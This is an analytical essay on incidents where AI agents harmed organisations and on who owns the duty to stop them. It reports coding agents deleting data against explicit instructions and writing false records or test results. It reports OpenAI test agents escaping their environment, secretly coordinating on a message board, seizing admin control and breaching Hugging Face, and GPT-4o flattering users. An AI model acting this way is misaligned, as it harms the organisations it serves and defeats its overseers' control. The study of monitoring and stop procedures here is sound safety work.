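*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) counts 188 incidents in which AI systems harmed an organisation without an outside attacker. Halamish and Tokarev work at Cyera, which benefits if companies worry about such harm. They collected 7,246 public reports covering September 2023 to May 2026 from incident databases, safety research, the security press and online discussions. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to select and group the relevant cases, then reviewed the results themselves. This left 344 cases relevant to businesses, including the 188.

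The figure of 188 is uncertain, partly because Halamish and Tokarev elsewhere define it differently, as the number of cases involving companies' live systems. Their three categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, for a sum of 218, which matches neither total. Some of their examples are complaints by individual users, including one whose agent reportedly deleted much of a Windows drive. They also report that PocketOS permanently lost some recent data, although Crane and Railway had both announced its recovery a month earlier.

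The selection of cases probably distorts the picture in more than one way. Companies can keep many failures private, particularly leaks of passwords and excessive permissions that nobody has yet exploited, and Halamish and Tokarev think they have found only a fraction of the cases. Deletions are harder to hide and more newsworthy, so the 65 they found may overstate the share of failures that are deletions. They found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, followed by a sharp rise that they link to the spread of coding agents. Wider use and greater press attention could produce such a rise even if each agent were becoming safer. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the count without knowing how many agents companies were running.

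### How the remedy depends on the diagnosis

If the model is at fault, its provider should train it to ask before taking irreversible steps, and the maker of the coding tool should test whether it does. An improved model would help many customers at once, including those who manage permissions badly. But Crane was already using what he considered the best model on the market, with explicit written rules. Deletions have also continued since then. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, September 2026) reported that an agent in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Even a very low failure rate is dangerous if one failure can destroy a company's only recent copy of its data.

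Blaming the user leads to training, stricter procedures and more approvals. Some users do remove protections that would have helped them. Adversa AI examined nine cases in which coding agents destroyed data, and attributes perhaps half to users who had turned off the guardrails. In another case, the agent acknowledged the instruction "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and then violated it. Approvals only help if somebody reads the requests, which is unlikely when an agent makes dozens in an afternoon. Training Crane to choose narrower tokens would have achieved little unless Railway also made clear what each token could do.

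A company that treats access as the cause of a deletion gives the agent narrower tokens, separates its databases and adds a delay before data is deleted. These limits work whether the agent misunderstood its task, ignored a rule or followed a careless request, and they also protect against human mistakes. They are the best first remedy for deletions because a company can adopt them without settling who was to blame. However, they slow work down, and somebody has to update them whenever the agent's task changes.

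Halamish and Tokarev recommend that an agent never have more access than the person it represents. This rule is sensible but too weak, because Kiro had its operator's permissions and PocketOS's agent used a token that Crane had created. Both agents needed less access than their users, so someone had to decide which permissions to withhold.

Access limits also do little to stop an agent from misusing a permission it needs. Halamish and Tokarev count 23 cases of silent damage, such as invented records or false test results that conceal broken code. An agent that has to write records can write false ones, and someone has to compare its work with an independent source to detect them.

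Replit, Railway and Amazon all tightened access or approval after their incidents, though they explained the failures differently. Railway's fix protects data stored at Railway, but it does not require anyone at PocketOS to find out which other credentials an agent can read on the company's computers, or what those credentials would let the agent delete.

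## Warnings that do not reach anyone able to stop the system

Railway's 48-hour delay helps only if somebody notices a mistaken deletion in time to cancel it. Many other safeguards also depend on someone noticing a problem and acting in time. A monitor may detect trouble within seconds, but the harm continues until a person, or a program someone set up to do so, stops the system.

### From signal to stop

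An effective response to a warning takes five steps. Someone or something must *observe* unusual behaviour. Someone must then *interpret* it as dangerous, *escalate* it to whoever can act, *decide* whether to stop the system and, if so, *stop* it.

Suppose the furniture retailer's monitoring software sends an alert at eleven on a Saturday night because the assistant has paid ninety refunds in an hour instead of the usual three. The night technician has to work out whether the cause is fraud or a recall of a faulty chair. If she suspects fraud, she has to reach somebody with authority over refunds. That person has to decide whether the possible losses justify inconveniencing honest customers, and an engineer then has to switch off the refund tool without taking down the ordering system. Although the software detected the problem on Saturday night, the response could take until Monday if the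 technician has no telephone number for the finance director.

A *decision right* is the recognised authority to take a given decision, such as stopping a system. Giving that authority to a named person is not enough, because that person may be asleep when a problem arises on a Saturday night. The retailer also has to settle who decides in their absence, how much evidence justifies a stop, and what happens if nobody decides. By default, a running system continues without anyone having to approve that choice. A technician who suspends refunds during a genuine recall will be criticised for it, whereas one who waits is not usually seen as having made a mistake.

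People who are allowed to stop a system need not be allowed to restart it. A company may want to let many people halt a test but very few resume it, because an unnecessary halt usually wastes some hours of work, while a premature restart can repeat the harm.

### What OpenAI's staff knew, and when

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI's staff had seen warnings weeks before the breach, while Anthropic discovered its own test incidents by searching old transcripts.

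In May, AI agents in OpenAI's training runs began leaving notes for one another on an internal service meant for distributing software packages. OpenAI had intended these agents to work separately, and calls the result a "message board". The table shows what staff learned from then on, according to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff knew | What they did |
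|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no action by the team |
| 27 June | Security responders traced an alert to ExploitGym agents that were using the message board and moving around the internal network | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 4–7 July | Agents had overloaded the package service and caused an outage; responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it | Took the service offline, rebuilt it with new restrictions, and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
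| 11–13 July | Staff did not know that agents were breaking into Hugging Face | Tests continued |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face had announced a security incident | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the incident affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity led responders to ExploitGym | Began stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | Evidence from both companies pointed to a single incident | Told Hugging Face and blocked ExploitGym from running |

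By the end of June, at least two groups at OpenAI had seen the message board. But OpenAI writes that the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July. They dealt with the compromised service fairly quickly. Rebuilding it also happened to wipe the message board, but agents had set up a new one by 8 July.

Investigators confirmed that the alerts of 27 June and 5 July had both correctly flagged misbehaviour by agents. The failures came later, when people had to judge how serious the behaviour was and tell others about it.

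Monitoring also failed from 8 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company already had software to monitor a model's *chain of thought*, the written reasoning it produces as it works. That software covered many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its present monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors it ran in its retrospective analysis.

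About 1,200 agents posted some 70,000 messages on the board, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack, according to outside investigators' figures reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened.

The two companies connected their investigations almost by accident. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to an intrusion. Willison (2026) identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised its own models were responsible, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

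The companies had been in contact three days earlier. Hugging Face had announced that the attackers were autonomous AI agents, and OpenAI's security staff knew that its agents had recently taken over an internal service. But OpenAI was asking as a worried customer, and it apparently had nobody responsible for checking whether an attack reported elsewhere had started on its own machines.

The law may not have required anyone to report the Hugging Face breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the EU AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but only once a model is on the market. OpenAI never released the research model that did most of the damage.

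### Whether a clearer right to stop would have helped

In OpenAI's description of 27 June, on-call staff "advised" that the run could continue, but OpenAI does not identify whom they advised or who made the decision. Perhaps the on-call staff had the authority to stop the run and chose not to, in which case the people responsible made a judgement that turned out badly. Or perhaps the authority belonged to someone who never heard about the alert, and the on-call staff's advice settled the matter because the run was already under way.

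Clearer authority to stop the run might have made no difference that day. ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so a network scan during the test was much less alarming than it would have been at a bank. The responders may also not have known that another team had seen agents on the internet a month before. Someone with undisputed authority could reasonably have let the run continue on the same evidence. The two observations were far more worrying together, because they meant that agents in separate runs could share what they found and had already reached the outside world. Hindsight makes that connection look easier than it was, but a single shared record of unexpected agent behaviour would have let the responders make it.

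Stopping the run on 27 June would not have prevented the breach by itself. The agents later used a different weakness, and the main research model had picked up its habits of probing and message-passing during training. Stopping would have given OpenAI time to find that out, if someone had investigated.

A clearer right to decide is more likely to have changed the restart on 7 July. By then responders knew that agents had seized administrator-level control of an internal service, which no reading of the test could justify. The tests were already off, so waiting would have done little harm beyond the delay. A single person with both the right to approve the restart and a duty to collect earlier reports about the same agents would probably have learned of the message board and had a strong reason to ask whether the agents would try again. OpenAI does not identify who approved the restart. The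 staff who repaired the service seem to have had a clear job, but probably no one was responsible for explaining the agents' behaviour across all three episodes.

In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), the outside security specialist Jake Williams argues that OpenAI's security team clearly knew that agents were exploiting the package service. He calls its failure to add monitoring "nothing short of negligence". He is right about what the team knew after 5 July. But the charge of negligence fits best if the people responsible for acting also understood the danger, and according to OpenAI, that understanding was scattered among different people.

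No independent review has checked that account. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. Their review covers the agents' conduct between 26 June and 13 July, so it leaves out the late-May observation and does not examine the staff's conduct.

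OpenAI wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in its summary the same day it wrote that they "should have". The second wording is a much larger admission, because it implies that someone at OpenAI had a duty to respond. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* quotes the milder wording but reports that the company missed the signs and failed to act on them.

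### A warning that reached the top

One warning did reach people with the power to act. Months before the breach, two OpenAI employees emailed senior executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to run as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees told the New York Times that the company added no security measures in response (the story appears in Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, 2026).

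*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same story, adds that, according to employees, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made most day-to-day security decisions. A spokesman replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns.

If the employees' account is accurate, the warning reached executives who could have ordered better monitoring but preferred to keep to the release schedule. In that case, someone was already responsible for the gap, and documenting the executives' authority more clearly would have confirmed that they were entitled to make that choice. The emails complained about monitoring in general and were sent before anyone could have known about the events of late May and June, so they do not show that executives ignored those particular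 signals.

They do support a point made in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026). The paper objects to describing the incident as the work of "rogue" agents and calls for investigators to examine how management designed the tests and what it decided. A US Senate subcommittee, the FTC and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries. Unlike the outside reviewers, these bodies can demand emails, which might reveal who approved the restart.

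### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI is adding a procedure for misbehaving models to its existing incident response plan. The procedure will list behaviours that staff must escalate, graded by severity, and specify which safety, security and other teams must join the response. It will also set out who has the authority to pause or end a run, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. OpenAI listed these measures under "Changes made", but in August it described most of them in the future tense.

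OpenAI's rule for urgent alerts was more developed. When chain-of-thought monitors detect something very serious, such as a model crossing a critical security boundary, they page staff at any hour. Those staff may end the experiment, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. This reverses the usual default, since staff who are uncertain must now justify continuing. OpenAI is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically when nobody answers the page.

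The timeline in the technical report gives a rough indication of how much such a limit could help. On 19 July the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In between, at 14:43, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's cloud storage. A pause half an hour after the alert would have come about two hours before the agents read the secrets, provided that it covered the right run.

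It is less clear that the rule would have helped on 27 June, when responders correctly worked out what the agents were doing and judged it tolerable. Whether the new procedure would force a pause in that situation depends on how OpenAI grades the behaviour. Its planned list of triggers includes unauthorised coordination between agents in different runs, which describes the message board exactly. If OpenAI gives that trigger a high severity, an on-call engineer will no longer have to decide alone whether such coordination is worrying.

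Stopping the system also proved difficult. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down every workload using the research model's family, but six days later it found and shut down another version. It has since been building tools to find and halt evaluations across the company. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards from training to release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), these include a mechanism that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and monitoring that automatically halts work if a model in training reaches the internet. With an automatic halt, nobody has to interpret that signal at night, but somebody still has to decide what triggers it and who may switch the model back on.

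OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, also reverses the default for training. The company now believes it should have structured safety documentation before continuing any large reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It describes its guidelines as early and expects to revise them.

All of this relies on employees being willing to raise an alarm. In early October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. One of the two, Tomek Korbak, was METR's technical contact at the company, and he says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR. The three wrote in an open letter that colleagues were now "afraid to speak" up. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026),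 OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on handling information, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident. OpenAI has not published the evidence, so outsiders cannot judge who is right. Even if the dismissals were justified, they may make engineers more hesitant to page an executive at night, and OpenAI's new procedure depends on engineers doing that.

### Unease without a measurement

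Decision-makers may also receive a warning but give it too little weight. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published a post-mortem on 2 May.

Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests gave good results, and the small share of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who judged the model by talking to it, reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. None of them identified the problem as sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-launch test that measured it. The company weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable results and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

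In this case, the testers noticed something and reported it, and the people responsible for the launch knew about it before deciding. Clearer decision rights would have changed the outcome only if they had given the testers a veto. But if testers could block any update that felt slightly off, they would presumably often block updates that had no real problem.

A measurement of sycophancy would have helped more. The evidence for the launch was also weaker than it looked, because people often enjoy flattery, and a trial that records what users like will tend to favour a flattering model. That limitation could be seen without knowing that this update was sycophantic. In response, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and decided that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even when the evidence was qualitative. The second change makes the testers' judgement a formal part of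 the launch decision, but the people who approve launches still make that decision.

### The operator in Uber's test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test automated driving struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in 2019.

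The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her and never identified her as a pedestrian, so it did not predict her path correctly. When it detected an emergency, it waited one second before braking, a delay that Uber's engineers had added to prevent needless stops after false alarms. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's software was in control, to keep the two systems from interfering with each other.

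The duty to stop in an emergency therefore fell largely on the operator, Vasquez. She already had the authority and the means to brake at any time, so defining her authority more clearly would not have helped. She was looking at her phone, which was streaming a television programme, and looked up too late. The NTSB found that her failure to watch the road was the probable cause of the crash.

The board also found contributory failures at Uber, including poor assessment of safety risks and ineffective oversight of its operators. People who supervise a machine that usually works well tend to stop paying attention, and Uber had not taken adequate precautions against this. In late 2017 it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. A camera recorded the operator on every trip, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety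 manager or formal safety plan.

As with OpenAI's message board, the company had evidence of dangerous behaviour in the recordings, but hardly anyone was looking at it. Supervisors had access to the video and could presumably have disciplined or retrained an operator. But the company seems to have lacked a firm duty to review the video regularly and somebody senior enough to take the cars off the road if the reviews found serious problems. This seems to be an unowned gap, and filling it might well have prevented the crash, because an operator who expects a supervisor to watch the video is less likely to stream television.

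Uber also received a more direct warning. The Information reported in December 2018 that a manager in Uber's testing operation had emailed executives and lawyers five days before the crash to complain that the cars were regularly in accidents. The warning was fairly clear, and it reached people who could have suspended testing. But five days is a short time for a large company to act on an email. To suspend testing that week, Uber would have needed someone with the authority to order it at once and a rule that made such a complaint sufficient grounds.

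Arizona prosecutors announced in March 2019 that they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The only person they charged was Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. She is not a pure example of Elish's moral crumple zone, because she could have stopped the car. The managers who removed the second operator and left the recordings mostly unwatched also had months in which they could have reduced the danger.

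## What audits and certificates show

An auditor who visited Uber's self-driving division in early 2018 would have found a camera in every test car, which would have supported a claim that Uber monitored its operators. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings, but the auditor would have learned this only by asking for evidence that they did.

An audit can be accurate and still mislead its readers, because its conclusion covers only certain systems, dates and questions.

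### What an auditor examines

Suppose the furniture retailer has repaired its refund tool. When the assistant proposes a refund above €50, the tool now sends the case to a clerk, who sees the assistant's recommendation and clicks "approve" or "reject". The retailer hires an auditor to report on this human review.

The auditor first decides which systems, departments and controls to examine, known as the *scope*. If the scope is the website assistant, the auditor will not look at an AI tool that a call-centre manager pays for with a company credit card. Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026), in *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations*, point out that AI tools used through consumer websites do not appear on standard registers of a company's equipment and software, so an auditor who works from the register will miss them. A supplier's report also leaves out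 the controls that the supplier assumes its customers have.

Organisations often influence the scope of their own audits. For the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 70 government bodies reported 433 AI systems and said they had not weighed opportunities against risks for more than half of these systems. The court concluded that these bodies had an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk.

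Next the auditor assesses the *design* of the control, asking whether it would achieve its purpose if everyone followed it. The retailer's review would fail here if the clerk could not see the customer's photograph of the damaged chair. To judge *operating effectiveness*, meaning whether the control worked in practice over a period, the auditor needs records from that period. SOC 2 reports, which deal mainly with a supplier's security, therefore come in two types. Type I covers design on a single date, and Type II also covers operation, usually over several months.

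Auditors rarely check every case. If 5% of the retailer's large refunds bypassed the clerk, a random sample of 25 would contain none of them about 28% of the time. If 1% did, the sample would contain none about 78% of the time. Sampling therefore finds common failures but often misses rare ones, which is a serious weakness when a single failure can do great harm. An overall rate can also hide a period of frequent failures, such as a night shift that approves everything.

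The period an audit covers matters because a control can lapse the day after the auditor leaves. The auditor usually compares the organisation with a standard, a law or the organisation's own description of its controls. If that description omits a duty, the organisation can neglect the duty completely and still pass.

### Evidence that a human review works

At the retailer, the auditor picks 25 refunds above €50 and finds a clerk's name, a time and the word "approve" for each. The procedure is dated and signed, and every clerk has a training certificate, so the auditor passes the control.

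One clerk leaves the day's refund cases until the end of the shift and clears three hundred of them in forty minutes, or one every eight seconds. An auditor who looked only for a name and a decision would miss this problem even after checking every refund of the year instead of 25. Every refund has both, even if the clerk clicked without comparing the photograph with the claim.

*Checkbox compliance* means meeting the letter of a requirement with evidence that does not show the risk is under control. It can happen without anyone being dishonest. The retailer described the control as "a clerk approves each refund", and the auditor tested that description and correctly found it to be true.

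The retailer could get much better evidence by planting false claims. Over a month, it might add 40 to the queue without warning the clerks, some with a photograph from an earlier claim and others with a different customer's order number. If the clerks reject 36, the review works well against errors of that kind. If they reject only three, the review is little more than a formality. The retailer should also confirm that the tool stops the payment after a rejection, and have a second person decide a sample of real cases without seeing the first decision.

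The clerks' ordinary rejection rate is of limited use because a rate of zero could mean either that the assistant is always right or that nobody reads the cases.

According to *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), a report by the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), some companies that supplied AI grades for job applications reviewed a random sample of the grades as well as those that recruiters had changed. The changed grades show which errors recruiters catch, and the random sample can reveal the errors they miss. At suppliers without a formal review process, the ICO found that reviewers typically had no training and did not work consistently or thoroughly.

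Planted claims and second reviews cost money, so some writers prefer to collect evidence automatically. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) describes an "attestation deficit", in which organisations have AI policies but cannot produce auditable proof that they enforce them. It proposes software that intercepts each use of AI, permits or blocks it, and writes a tamper-evident record. The proposal is untested. It would help with rules that software can apply, such as the €50 limit, but it would record the clerk's three hundred clicks without showing whether the clerk had examined the claims.

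Neither the audit nor a training certificate shows whether the clerk has enough time to judge three hundred cases.

### Full compliance with a flawed standard

The auditor at the retailer tested a badly worded control. Published standards can also contain badly worded controls, which affect every organisation that follows them. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) investigated what could still go wrong if an organisation complied perfectly with a security standard.

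Six researchers with an average of 14 years' experience in digital security read three US standards line by line, with at least three researchers reading each standard. They kept only the concerns they all agreed on, which left 148. Four outside experts who worked with the standards professionally then assessed 49 of these. The table gives the results for each standard.

| Standard | What it protects | Controls | Concerns found | Experts confirmed | Experts found plausible | Experts rejected |
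|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS Publication 1075 | Federal tax information | 309 | 81 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| PCI DSS | Payment-card data | 851 | 46 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| NERC CIP 007-6 | Computer systems of the electric grid | 79 | 21 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

About half of the concerns (76) involved processes that the standard did not define well enough to be secure. Another 45 could expose data even if staff followed the standard exactly. For instance, the tax standard did not require technicians to check a backup before restoring it after an attack, so they could reinstall the attacker's software along with the data. Another 24 involved ambiguous wording, and three involved rules that nobody could enforce, such as requirements for guards and badges that would apply to employees working from home.

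Many of the concerns were about unclear responsibility. The tax standard required a review of access policies every three years or after a "significant change", but did not specify who should do the review or which changes were significant. A review by a recruitment employee with no security training would have met the requirement. The payment-card standard required companies to correct weaknesses found in simulated attacks, but did not specify who must do it or by when. The grid standard did not specify who was responsible for the action in any of the 21 concerns about it. Stevens and colleagues attribute much of this to the passive voice, since a sentence such as "policies must be reviewed" does not name a reviewer.

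A standard written this way can leave a duty without an owner in every organisation that copies its wording into a policy. Unclear ownership contributed to security violations at Duke Energy, a large American power company. NERC, which sets and enforces the grid standards, fined Duke $10 million for 127 security infractions between 2015 and 2018, and identified "confusion regarding expectations and ownership of tasks" as a key problem.

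The figure of 148 is the researchers' own count. Experts confirmed 36 of 49 concerns, but they mostly saw those the researchers considered most dangerous, so this does not mean that three-quarters of the whole list would hold up. All but one of the confirmations concern tax and payment-card data. The expert on the grid standard, who had helped to write many of NERC's standards, said that other documents in the same family cover some of the risks; the researchers had deliberately read each standard on its own.

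Reading them that way was still reasonable, because all four experts had seen auditors use these documents as line-by-line checklists. The experts, who worked for New York City's cybersecurity agency, rejected two concerns about tax data because the city already did more than the standard required, including encrypting whole tax records. A capable team had done what the standard left out on its own initiative, but an auditor who checks only what the standard requires can't tell whether another organisation has done the same.

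Standards bodies have since revised some of this material, so the individual flaws may be out of date. The researchers also found that there was generally no clear channel for reporting that a mandatory control was unsafe. They tried nine times to reach the tax authority and received only automated replies. Two organisations that handle reports of software flaws said that defects in a standard were outside their remit. A working group on the payment-card standard did accept the findings, and the standard's next version extended protection beyond the part of the network that holds card data.

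### Certification and breaches

Auditors certified in September 2013 that the American retail chain Target complied with the payment-card standard, but the company suffered a massive data breach that November.

The timing of audits may explain some of these failures. One payment-card assessor told Stevens and colleagues that companies often delay repairs, then assign one or two full-time employees to finish them in the 30 to 40 days before an inspection. New York City's compliance team spent about four months preparing for its tax-data audit, and power companies often spend a year. Some organisations then neglect security until the next audit. Their certificates reflect their security at its best, so a customer who reads one six months later may be relying on controls that have lapsed.

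Target's case does not show that certification is useless, since nobody counts the breaches that a certified company's controls prevented. The evidence in favour of governance measures has a similar weakness. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi cite an IBM survey in which 68% of organisations that had suffered breaches had no AI governance policy, but the figure covers only organisations with breaches. If 68% of the others also had no policy, having one made no measurable difference. The figure is also limited as evidence about certification, because a policy involves much less than a certificate.

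A fair test would compare breach rates at certified and uncertified companies of similar size, in the same industry and equally attractive to attackers. Even that comparison could mislead. Careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate, which would make certification look more effective than it is, but they are also more likely to detect and report a breach, which would make it look less effective. In 2020 Stevens and colleagues wrote that the actual efficacy of these standards was not well understood. Neither Target's breach nor IBM's percentage shows how well the standards work, so a buyer should not treat a certificate as a measured reduction in risk.

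### Duties that public auditors found unassigned

Public bodies have begun to audit AI in use, and their reports are some of the best evidence on whether duties are left without an owner in ordinary conditions, not just before a disaster. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) assessed the algorithms against a framework covering governance, data and model, privacy, and IT controls. Three of the nine met all the basic requirements.

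The court chose algorithms with a large effect on citizens and a high risk of misuse, so the result is not a failure rate for Dutch government as a whole. It also considered only algorithms in current use, which excluded a model the tax administration had used to select benefit applications for manual checks. The tax administration had switched it off in 2020, and the Dutch data-protection authority found the model's use of nationality discriminatory.

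Two of the nine bodies had outsourced the development and management of their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. One was the National Office for Identity Data, which used an algorithm to judge the quality of passport photographs. According to the full Dutch-language report, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst*, the contract contained no clear agreements about the algorithm. The office did not know which characteristics the algorithm used and could not check that it still worked properly. The office would have had no reliable way to find out if the algorithm rejected photographs of people of some nationalities more often than others.

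This is a strong candidate for an unowned gap. The office remained formally responsible, since the court holds that outsourcing does not relieve a public body of its duties, but it could not inspect the algorithm and had no contractual right to do so. The supplier presumably could have inspected it, but the contract did not clearly require this. The court found that nobody at the office could rule out discrimination by the algorithm, not that any had occurred.

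The ICO found a similar gap in the UK. Between August 2023 and May 2024, its auditors examined companies that develop or supply AI tools for recruitment, with the companies' consent. One company had built a large database of job candidates from public profiles and sold recruiters an AI tool to search it. The company did not check the search results and relied on recruiters to report candidates who did not fit the vacancy. But it had not told recruiters that it relied on them, and had given them no way to report an error.

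The recruiters could see the bad matches but did not know they were expected to report them, so the company, which could have corrected the search, received no reports. Formally, a human reviewed every result, because a recruiter always read the list of candidates.

The ICO also found that several suppliers had mistaken their legal role. Under UK data-protection law, a *controller* decides why and how to use personal data, and a *processor* uses it only on the controller's instructions. The controller has more duties, including identifying a lawful basis for using the data. One supplier had built a candidate database and trained its search tool before it had any clients, yet its contracts named it as the processor and the recruiters as the controllers. The ICO concluded that the recruiters could not have been controllers for work done before they became clients.

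The law assigns the duty to identify a lawful basis to whoever controls the data in practice, so someone was always legally responsible, but nobody took responsibility for it day to day. The supplier had not identified a lawful basis because it considered that the recruiters' job, and the recruiters had no power over what the supplier had already done. Every contract named a controller, so an audit that checked only for that would have missed the problem.

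Suppliers can save money by leaving a duty unassigned instead of performing it. The ICO reports that some suppliers tried to pass all responsibility for compliance to recruiters, usually under vague contracts that in some cases seemed deliberately broad.

### Findings of plain non-compliance

Most of the auditors' findings can be explained without assuming a gap that nobody owned. Six of the nine Dutch bodies could not establish that only staff who needed access to the algorithm and its data had it. Access management is a long-established duty in computing, and the Algemene Rekenkamer notes that it has reported such problems in central government for years. At three of the six, IT management was the main weakness, and the Rekenkamer wanted them to demonstrate that their controls were effective. This finding concerns operating effectiveness, since a written access policy would not have satisfied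 the Rekenkamer.

The Dutch police had not assessed the privacy risks of a system that forecasts where and when crime is likely, or checked it for bias. They had also collected nationality data that the system did not use. In the UK, some recruitment tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain legally protected characteristics, and others guessed applicants' gender or ethnicity from their names. A supplier of game-based tests had not reviewed its risk assessments since 2019, despite several significant changes to its product. Each organisation decided what its own system did and could have followed the relevant rule.

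The line between the two groups is not entirely certain, because auditors usually establish that an organisation did not meet a requirement, not why. Perhaps nobody in the Dutch police was responsible for checking for bias, or perhaps somebody was but lacked the expertise. The court found that such expertise was not standard at the bodies it examined. The outsourced algorithm and the recruiters' missing reporting route are clearer cases because the auditors described who knew what and who could act.

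One of the Dutch auditors' findings could belong in either group. Organisations processing large volumes of data often relied on error messages, and assumed the algorithm was working if there were none. They did not always compare the input data with the results, so a citizen's file could disappear during processing without anyone noticing. Equifax's staff had likewise assumed that nothing was wrong because they saw no alerts from a monitoring device that had stopped working.

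The companies accepted 97% of the ICO's 296 recommendations in full and the rest in part, but accepting a recommendation is only a promise to act on it. The ICO later reviewed evidence of progress at certain companies with significant outstanding risks. However, its auditors worked by reading policies and other documents and interviewing staff, a method better suited to finding missing procedures than to measuring a tool's accuracy.

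In the Netherlands, the responsible minister of state asked for expert advice on whether the government could safely keep using the six deficient algorithms. It was sensible to ask before switching anything off, because the court had found that abandoning an algorithm can mean more manual work and fewer warnings of abuse. But the advice came from information and privacy officers inside the organisations that had just failed the audit, and they approved continued use. Some of the audited bodies disputed the findings, and the court called the responses of the police and the migration directorate worrying.

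### Enforcing New York City's hiring law

The New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, which covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Employers that use such software must have it independently audited for bias every year, publish the results and tell candidates that they use it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and can seek financial penalties. The Comptroller's audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

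RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance that the department had missed, while the department had found one. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's compliance reviews.

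If the comptroller's staff were right about the facts, an employer that uses such software and publishes no audit is simply breaking the law. The department's failure is also partly ordinary, because it had a clear duty and the power to act on it, and other officials found more than it did when they looked.

The department had particular trouble, however, when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the comptroller's newsletter, reprinted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Job applicants often do not know that software is screening them, so they have no reason to complain. The department cannot perform its duty without information that the employer holds and has a motive to withhold. This makes the detection of hidden tools a plausible unowned gap in a law that otherwise assigns responsibilities clearly.

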